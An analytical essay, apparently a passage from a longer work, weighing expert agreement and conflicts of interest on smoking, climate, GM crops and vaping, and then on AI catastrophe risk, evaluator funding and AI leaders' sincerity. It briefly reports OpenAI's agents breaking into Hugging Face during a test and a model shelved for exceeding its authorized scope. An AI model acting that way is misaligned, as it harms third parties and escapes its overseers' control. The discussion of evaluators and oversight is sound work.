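*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes an extreme case of copying. Kauk asked 241 AI language models from 33 developers a survey question about human extinction, and their answers clustered around 10%, the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. Someone who already knew the polls would learn almost nothing about the risk from the models' answers.

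Experts can also lose their independence by relying on the same data, or because whoever invited them already knew what they would say. So the size of a panel means little until we know how its members were chosen.

### The committee of 1964

In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, needed a verdict on smoking that the cigarette companies couldn't dismiss as biased. That July he met representatives of government agencies, medical associations, health charities and the industry's own Tobacco Institute. They drew up a list of about 150 scientists and doctors, and each organization could strike out any name without giving a reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking and health. He appointed ten men from the remaining names, about half of them smokers. The committee's first executive director lost the post after telling a newspaper that the evidence suggested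 tobacco was a health hazard.

The industry had been free to remove anyone it feared, so the committee was less likely than most to condemn cigarettes on weak evidence. Its conclusion in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men therefore carried unusual weight. The evidence included seven independent studies that had together followed more than a million men in the United States, Britain and Canada. All seven found many more lung cancer deaths among smokers, so a mistake in one study couldn't explain the overall result.

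Terry's rules kept out the epidemiologists who knew most about the subject and had published their conclusions, so the committee had to rely on outside consultants for some of that knowledge. The committee also wrongly called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, which suited the companies, and no Surgeon General corrected this until 1988.

The American Medical Association could have given the committee's report further independent support, but in early 1964 it accepted $10 million for research from the cigarette companies, and it took more than a decade to endorse the report. Its silence in those years was poor evidence that doctors had doubts.

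### How many climate researchers agree

Researchers have tried to measure agreement on climate directly. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman reported a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, 82% of whom said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Among the 77 who specialized in climate and published mostly on it, 75 said so.

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or climate change. About a third took a position on whether humans were causing the warming, and 97% of those said that they were. Critics complained that the 97% leaves out the two-thirds of papers that took no position, and that the raters were volunteers from Cook's website, which rebuts climate skeptics. Cook's team had a partial answer, because it had also asked scientists to rate their own papers. Of the papers they rated as taking a position,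 97% accepted human causation. In 2021 a team led by Mark Lynas, the former GM crop protester, sampled 3,000 more recent papers and found four that were skeptical.

Skeptics have a better objection, that climate scientists have a stake of their own. If alarm brings grants, thousands of grant holders might agree because it pays, just as Goldman feared that a whole field might exaggerate its evidence. More surveys of grant holders can't answer this, but agreement from people with the opposite interest can, and there is plenty of it. Exxon's own scientists made projections that matched those of academics, and Richard Muller's team, funded partly by Charles Koch, confirmed the warming. Governments, including Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, must also approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, and in 2021 they approved the statement that human influence on the warming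 is unequivocal.

None of these counts measures agreement on how much damage the warming will do or what governments should pay to prevent it. A speaker with a fossil-fuel tie who says a carbon tax is a bad idea isn't contradicting the 97%.

### The GM crops panel

In 2016 a US National Academies committee of 20, chaired by Fred Gould, an entomologist at North Carolina State University, found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe than conventional ones. The committee reviewed about 900 studies, heard from 80 speakers, including prominent critics of GM crops, and read hundreds of public comments. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and Western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it, and found no differences that suggested GM food was causing disease.

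Opponents began attacking the panel's membership before the report came out. In the most careful criticism, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members had a financial interest, such as a patent or research money from industry, that the report didn't disclose. The Academies replied that the members had no conflicts under the institution's own rules. That reply was weak, because readers wanted to know about the ties whether or not they counted as conflicts under the rules.

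But 14 of the committee's 20 members had no industry ties, and all 20 signed the conclusions. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than a verdict from 14 people who had worked alone, because the committee deliberated together and some members may have deferred to others. The committee also reached a conclusion the companies didn't want, that GM crops had not visibly sped up the growth of American yields.

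Better reassurance comes from Europe, where politicians and the public were mostly hostile to GM crops. In 2010 the European Commission published a summary of 130 projects it had funded over 25 years, involving more than 500 research groups. It concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. If the American panel had been biased toward Monsanto, publicly funded European research should have reached a different conclusion.

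### Vaping and the 95% figure

This test is less clear for vaping, because respected bodies without tobacco money seem to disagree. Cochrane's reviewers find high-certainty evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do, with about three or four extra quitters for every hundred people who try. The World Health Organization said in December 2023 that e-cigarettes sold as consumer products had not been shown to help people quit at the population level, and called for urgent action to keep them from children.

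Both statements can be true. Cochrane's reviewers mainly pooled trials in which smokers who wanted to quit received e-cigarettes, often with advice. The World Health Organization was asking what happens when shops sell them to everyone, including people who keep smoking while they vape and teenagers who never smoked. Cochrane's statement therefore doesn't show that flavored vapes should be on open sale, and the World Health Organization's doesn't show that vaping can't help a smoker.

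Opponents of each body also point to its funder. The charity Cancer Research UK has funded the Cochrane work. Bloomberg Philanthropies, which has funded the World Health Organization's reports on tobacco, also finances campaigns against flavored e-cigarettes. Neither funder makes money from the answer, but either could prefer to support people who share its outlook.

Public Health England, then a government agency, caused a bigger row in August 2015 with a review by academics that put e-cigarettes at around 95% less harmful than cigarettes. The figure came from a 2013 meeting in London, at which 12 experts scored 12 nicotine products on 14 kinds of harm. Cigarettes scored near 100 and e-cigarettes 4. The experts had no long-term data on e-cigarettes and acknowledged lacking hard evidence for most of the harms of most of the products. They were not chosen by a formal procedure. One had consulted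 for an e-cigarette distributor, and another had advised companies that sold treatments for smokers. The *Lancet* wrote in an editorial that the agency had built on an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation".

The review team replied that the estimate didn't depend on that meeting. They said that most of the chemicals that make smoke dangerous are absent from e-cigarette vapor, and that most of the rest are present at less than 5% of their level in smoke. This is a decent argument, and it would be just as good if it came from a paid consultant. But the 95% figure is still not a measurement, because nobody knows what inhaling the remaining chemicals for 30 years does.

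The 95% figure spread quickly through ministers' speeches, stop-smoking leaflets and trade association websites. The Royal College of Physicians said in 2016 that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of that of smoking, but it drew on much of the same evidence. Someone who heard "95%" from a dozen sources might have thought there were a dozen separate estimates. In 2018 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence themselves and concluded that smokers who switch completely take in far less of many toxic substances, but they gave no percentage. There is therefore good independent support for the claim that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, but little for the precise figure.

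### Surveys of AI experts

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the closest AI equivalent to Terry's committee. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries and by international bodies such as the UN. The report did not exclude people with public positions, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known risk advocates. It treats loss of control over AI as a possibility that needs study, reports that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and doesn't recommend particular policies.

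The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

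AI Impacts asked these researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first covered any AI-related cause, the second covered only a failure to control advanced AI systems, and the third set a limit of 100 years. The median answer to the first version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median was 5% in the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

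Newspapers tend to report the survey question as if it were only about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 round that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. But the question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead author, says that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two, and that the share for literal extinction may be low.

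The low response rate is a concern because researchers worried about AI may be more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds mostly with details from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. The team paid respondents $50 each, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

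This is a good reply to the suspicion that activists flooded the survey, but it also makes the answers less valuable. If a researcher can't remember ever thinking about a question, her answer is weak evidence, even if her funding gives her no stake in it. Her 5% may be a number she read somewhere, or what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I don't know". Researchers who had thought about the question a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but some of them had presumably taken up the subject because it already worried them.

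The form of a question can greatly change the answers. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts objects that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who think hard about AI risk don't usually arrive at tiny numbers. Even so, it is hard to put much trust in the difference between 5% and 10%.

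Skeptics like to quote a result from a University College London survey that asked a different question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers collected in mid-2024 from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers. When asked what one thing worried them most, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. Overall, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

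O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and they criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future. But their result doesn't contradict the other survey, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Their response rate was also lower. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people they analyzed were about 4% of the 99,516 invited.

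The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and people with a strong forecasting record, known as superforecasters, for specific predictions and later checks how accurate they were. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Bloomberg's own view was that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

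In an earlier tournament, in 2022, the institute's median AI expert gave a catastrophe of that size about a 12% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it about 2%. The participants exchanged arguments for months and barely moved toward each other. Superforecasters have the better general record, which favors the lower figure. But both groups underestimated AI progress in mathematics, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

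Some of the most alarming figures come from questions that are milder than the figures suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane has cost more than $100 billion. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. This helps people correct mistakes, but it also means the experts did not reach their final agreement independently.

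### Who pays the AI experts

A survey of researchers is only a survey of independent experts if the researchers have no stake, and many AI researchers have one. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. They found that 44 had at least one author working in industry, and 87 used a pre-trained model, which nearly always came from industry. They didn't count research grants, so the real share with ties is probably higher. They cite an estimate that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also say that dependence on company models does not prove that companies control the research.

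In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. At least two of the technology companies had been top-level sponsors of the main machine learning conference every year since 2015. All but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organizer who worked, or had recently worked, at such a company. The exception had organizers from banks. Abdalla and Abdalla don't accuse the technology companies of intending to distort research, because only lawsuits revealed what the tobacco companies intended.

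It's unclear which way this money would push opinions about catastrophe. A cigarette company always gained from a finding that smoking was safe, but an AI company might want researchers to say that its products are harmless, or that they are powerful enough to be frightening. If the effect were as large as in research on passive smoking, though, there should be a gap between researchers inside and outside industry. AI Impacts reports that both groups gave medians of at least 5% in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and that 7% of them were most worried about hype, compared with 4% of the others. These gaps suggest slightly less concern among company researchers. University researchers aren't a perfect comparison group, since many have industry grants or hope for industry jobs.

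The leaders of AI companies seem to differ more from outside experts. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. This gap fits the capture charge in one respect, since a company raising money gains when people believe progress will be fast. The gap could also exist because the heads know more about what their unreleased models can do.

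Philanthropic money raises the opposite suspicion. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a major funder of work on AI catastrophe and has supported both AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts says it has little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the survey's budget goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This answers fairly well the charge that the team slants results to keep its grants, but it doesn't address selection. A foundation that worries about AI would naturally support people who think the question is worth asking.

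A survey's funder has more influence over the questions than over the answers, so the questions are the place to look for a sponsor's effect. The 1,580 researchers didn't work for AI Impacts, and most had probably never heard of its donors. The London team, which disliked the focus on extinction, chose a question that made extinction look like a minor concern.

Outside evaluators of AI models can depend on the company for access and on donors who worry about AI for money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. OpenAI invited them to do so, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both nonprofits live mainly on donations, many from people who worry about AI. Their two dependencies push their judgment in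 opposite directions, which is better than if both favored the same conclusion. An evaluator with neither would be better still, but nobody can examine a company's private records without its permission unless the law provides for it.

Witnesses chosen for their views are the weakest kind of evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't show how many.

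### What the experts agree on

Experts agree most clearly that the risk deserves serious work. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety, and 51% gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. That 51% is about 760 people, a small fraction of everyone AI Impacts invited but too many to dismiss as a few insiders with a financial motive. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 475 members of the main US association for AI, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing human-level AI.

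The AI Impacts respondents don't agree on the probability. About half put the risk below 10%, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Someone at 2% would want very different things from a government than someone at 30%, and the survey doesn't show which of them is right.

They don't agree on timing either, and sometimes a researcher's answer depends on the wording. Portfolio reports that the respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the corresponding date was 2098. In the London survey, 51% agreed that human-level AI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither.

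They are most evenly divided over the remedy. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of the AI Impacts respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since December 2024. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a Cybernews poll from October 2026 in which nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced AI, another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. But Cybernews asked only 103 people, a few weeks after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction.

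These results limit how far a funded speaker on either side can claim the support of independent experts. Someone on a safety foundation's grant has plenty of support if she says that AI catastrophe needs serious research, but not if she says that catastrophe is nearly certain or that researchers agree on a pause. An AI company's lobbyist is wrong if he says that no serious researcher worries about catastrophe, since about 760 do. He has some support if he says that slowing down would be a mistake, because about a third of the researchers who answered would be more optimistic with a faster pace.

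## The capture charge against those who warn of AI catastrophe

Surveys of researchers support the claim that AI catastrophe deserves serious work, but they can't show why any particular risk advocate makes that claim. Critics increasingly say the reason is money. They have made the capture charge against AI executives, grant-funded nonprofits, researchers who resigned and, less often, professors. These groups have different financial ties, so evidence that clears one may not clear another.

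### Regulation, distraction or hype

In his October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Anthropic had just supported California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to disclose more about safety and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, no other major AI company had publicly backed the bill.

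A month later Sacks extended the charge to philanthropists. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She said the largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

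Sacks repeated the charge against Anthropic in August 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow down together and to let outside evaluators such as METR work in their offices. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, replied, "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff." Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, quotes this reply approvingly.

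AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, accuses the companies of something nearly opposite. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with the Plaza Hotel meeting, after which the cigarette companies asked for more evidence of present harm. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future harm, so that politicians forget about discrimination and deepfakes and conclude that only the companies can control what they have built.

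These accusations lead to different predictions. If Sacks is right, warnings should lead to rules that the big companies want. If Kayser-Bril is right, they should lead to fewer or weaker rules. A third version, that talk of danger is advertising, doesn't depend on rules, because software said to be capable of ending civilization also sounds capable enough for businesses to use. A company could have all three motives, but an accuser who switches between them can count almost any event as confirmation.

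Kayser-Bril has no document like the tobacco companies' records of the Plaza meeting. He raises the idea of a secret meeting in 2023, then says it is more likely that executives noticed the story worked. He also remarks that the nuclear industry always minimized its risks and never tried such a trick, which is a reason to doubt that the trick works. His claim that US government documents from years such as 2016 never list societal collapse among AI's risks is shaky, because a White House report of October 2016 described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct. The report concluded that such fears should have little effect on current policy, which supports his broader point that officials used to focus more on other things.

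### Who pays the evaluators and campaigners

In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed on X that METR depends on Anthropic's share price. Bass (2026) argues that Moskovitz put Anthropic stock worth more than $7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures, that the foundation pays for the network around METR, and that METR therefore can't hurt Anthropic without putting its own funding at risk. He concludes, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll."

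METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from their employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from them. Its named donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. However, the list is incomplete, and it does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Townhall says directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor.

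Moskovitz's stake is real. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify Bass's claims, reports that Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the top of the range. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit. This answers a charge of greed, but a foundation can also have an interest in its investments growing.

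Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI catastrophe in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't have created its interest in the subject. Townhall says Moskovitz led Anthropic's first big funding round, but Tallinn did. Moskovitz was one of several other investors.

METR's personal ties are a better reason for concern than its donors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has been fairly open about this. She says in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and she has also said that she sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict.

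Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the condition on shares better than the one on operational dependence, since it can't do this work unless Anthropic gives it access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The same NDTV report says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, and that both companies choose their reviewers.

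The obvious check is whether METR is gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Its most damaging investigation so far concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that incident was far larger than anything Anthropic had disclosed, so the investigation shows little about favoritism.

Some campaigners do take Anthropic's money. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. According to a calculation in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, at least $5.5 million more went from undisclosed donors through the group to election committees, although the group lists transparency as its top priority for AI companies. Listeners can fairly discount Public First Action's advertisements as Anthropic's lobbying. Research groups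 usually depend on foundations instead. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including a $22.7 million grant.

Other accusers make the mistake Pielke's critics made and infer ties from opinions. In May 2026 Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, and Dean Ball, a former Trump official, called in the *New York Times* for mandatory audits of AI developers. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called the article a corporate memo from Anthropic. Buchanan did advise Anthropic, and the article disclosed it. The case against Ball rested mostly on the similarity between his views and Anthropic's. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that by late June Ball had taken a job at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

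The Stanford Review builds a larger case from friendships, forum accounts and past jobs. It treats Steven Adler's former post at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to the network behind a "premeditated" campaign to slow AI, but that institute promotes technological progress. The Review's better evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on September 8. The *Wall Street Journal* published his story 18 minutes before he posted it himself, from an account less than a week old. Somebody clearly planned this, but whistleblowers usually plan, as Wigand did with *60 Minutes*, and planning is weak evidence of whether they believe what they say.

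### The company leaders

Emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the closest equivalent to the tobacco files. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they feared a company structure that could let him become a dictator by controlling advanced AI. They were negotiating over who would run the company, so raising this fear was useful to them, but they evidently expected him to take it seriously.

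The emails are evidence that OpenAI's founders weren't lying, because they talked about dangerously powerful AI in private too. The emails also show that the founders wanted to win. Scott Alexander, who defends the leaders' sincerity on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, cites the *New Yorker*'s account of a 2017 presentation in which Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. His recollection is weaker evidence than a document. There is hardly any comparable evidence about Anthropic, and nobody has published its internal discussions of which regulations would help it.

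All three of the best-known leaders warned early. Musk told an audience at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and called it probably our biggest existential threat. Alexander says this was before Musk had any business ventures in AI, which slightly overstates the case, because Musk had invested in the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it that January. But an investor in an AI company gains little by frightening people about AI, so that stake is a poor explanation for his warning.

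Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He started OpenAI that December, though his email to Musk shows that he was thinking about a project by May. He also wanted governments to regulate the technology, ideally with rules that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". His early record therefore shows that he did not invent the fear for OpenAI's sake, but also that he already wanted rules that would favor some developers over others.

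Amodei's record needs more careful reading. The transcript that Alexander cites is from October 27, 2013, when Amodei, then a biologist, debated strategy with people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. Joining that debate isn't the same as giving a warning. In 2016 he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covers accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking things over and says that extreme scenarios aren't needed to discuss the subject. Altman's 2015 post is better evidence, since it thanks several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dates his own realization to some time after he joined the field in 2014. That date is later than the documents, and people who embellish their past usually claim an earlier one.

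Altman's thanks also mean that he and Amodei were not separate witnesses.

The leaders look less sincere when acting on their warnings would require a sacrifice. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for the moratorium observed it. Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter was published.

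OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept some of its largest runs on hold, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, so continuing might have led to a worse scandal or a government order. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. Shelving a finished model gives up revenue, which is good evidence that the company believed its own test results. But a product that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell safely, and a company with no opinion about extinction might have done the same.

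Anthropic has acted both for and against its commercial interest. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, just as keeping the pledge was likely to become expensive. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no incident had prompted it.

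Anthropic's delay looks costlier than anything Liggett did, but the same questions apply. The company had sold shares to the public earlier that month, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, it had also released two new models in November, and its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. A one-day move in a newly listed stock could have many causes, but investors didn't visibly punish the decision. The real cost depends on whether competitors use the six weeks to overtake the company.

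Some of the leaders' factual claims have failed, and the failures mostly made AI look more powerful than it was:

- In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei led research, withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.
- In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's own figure for its merged code was a little over 80% in May 2026, and most firms were presumably well behind.
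- In July 2023 he told a Senate committee that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks.

OpenAI called the GPT-2 decision an experiment in caution, so it was a mild error. The coding forecast was too early, and claims of that kind also help sell software.

The biological claim is harder to score. In the only randomized laboratory trial so far, published in early 2026, 153 novices tried tasks involved in making a virus, with or without help from AI models. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which doesn't suggest a large effect. But the estimated improvement from AI on a typical single task was 1.4-fold (range 0.74 to 2.62), and the trial ran in the summer of 2025, at the start of the period Amodei named. The trial is evidence against the claim that the models of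 2025 would turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't settle what the models of late 2026 can do.

This list of errors began with famous failures, so it is not a fair measure of the leaders' record. They also correctly predicted that AI would improve quickly when most forecasters expected less progress. Their record gives more reason to distrust their dates than the general direction they predicted.

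### The grant-funded groups

Hardly anyone has sued or hacked the nonprofits, so the absence of damning files means very little. The Stanford Review's research unintentionally helps them on prior positions. It reports that Barnes joined the Effective Altruism Forum in 2014 and founded a student society for the movement in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed. This suggests that Anthropic's success didn't create her outlook, although a forum account isn't a statement about AI.

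This early involvement is what we would expect if the charge of selection were true, and many of the people funded know each other because they met through the same movement. Weiss-Blatt is right that the result can look more like a grassroots consensus than it is. The student blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that the landscape is more fragmented than that, and that most people fear job losses and cheating more than extinction. He has a point about the public, but when hundreds of groups share a few donors, their judgments are not all independent.

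METR has published findings that an organization paid to exaggerate AI would probably have kept quiet. In July 2025 it reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. In March 2026 it corrected its measure of how long a task AI models can complete, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Both results made AI look less capable, which is hard to fit into Bass's story of a machine that profits from fear, though neither shows that METR is tough on its hosts.

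The evidence on biology has been weaker. In October 2023 a team including Kevin Esvelt, a co-founder of the nonprofit SecureBio, reported that a version of Meta's Llama 2 model without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The team had no comparison group using only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the model added. A RAND study three months later included such a group and found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. SecureBio is now one of Anthropic's evaluators, which is a reason to check whether its reports include a control group.

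### The people who quit

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, and he had sold his company to it ten years earlier, so he gave up less than a younger employee would have. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without worrying about the effect on Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. His credibility comes mainly from the direction in which he changed his mind. He had thought human-level AI was decades away, and he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. Alexander attributes that regret to Yoshua Bengio, but Bengio made a milder comment to the BBC, saying he felt lost.

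Hinton also made a well-known wrong prediction in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since said that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong. He was optimistic about AI at the time, so the mistake shows a habit of expecting too much too soon and no sign of a funder's influence.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, which could have cost him about $2 million in shares. After journalists published the exit papers, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. As with Wigand, the loss he could have expected when he refused is what counts. He had also published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined the company.

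None of this makes him right. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, far above the median in the surveys. His group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast superhuman coding systems in 2027. In December 2025 the group moved its estimated date for fully automated coding several years later and published its reasons. Someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to do that.

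How much Coxon gave up is less certain. Alexander says he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Townhall says he had been at Anthropic no more than four months, and an NDTV report from September says he left before his shares vested. He therefore gave up only the prospect of owning shares, though a valuable one, since Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and its public offering in November. Townhall adds that he held a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. That fits selection, but a scholarship four years earlier is a poor reason to give up the chance of a fortune. His accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" was also aimed at Anthropic, in which Good Ventures owns shares.

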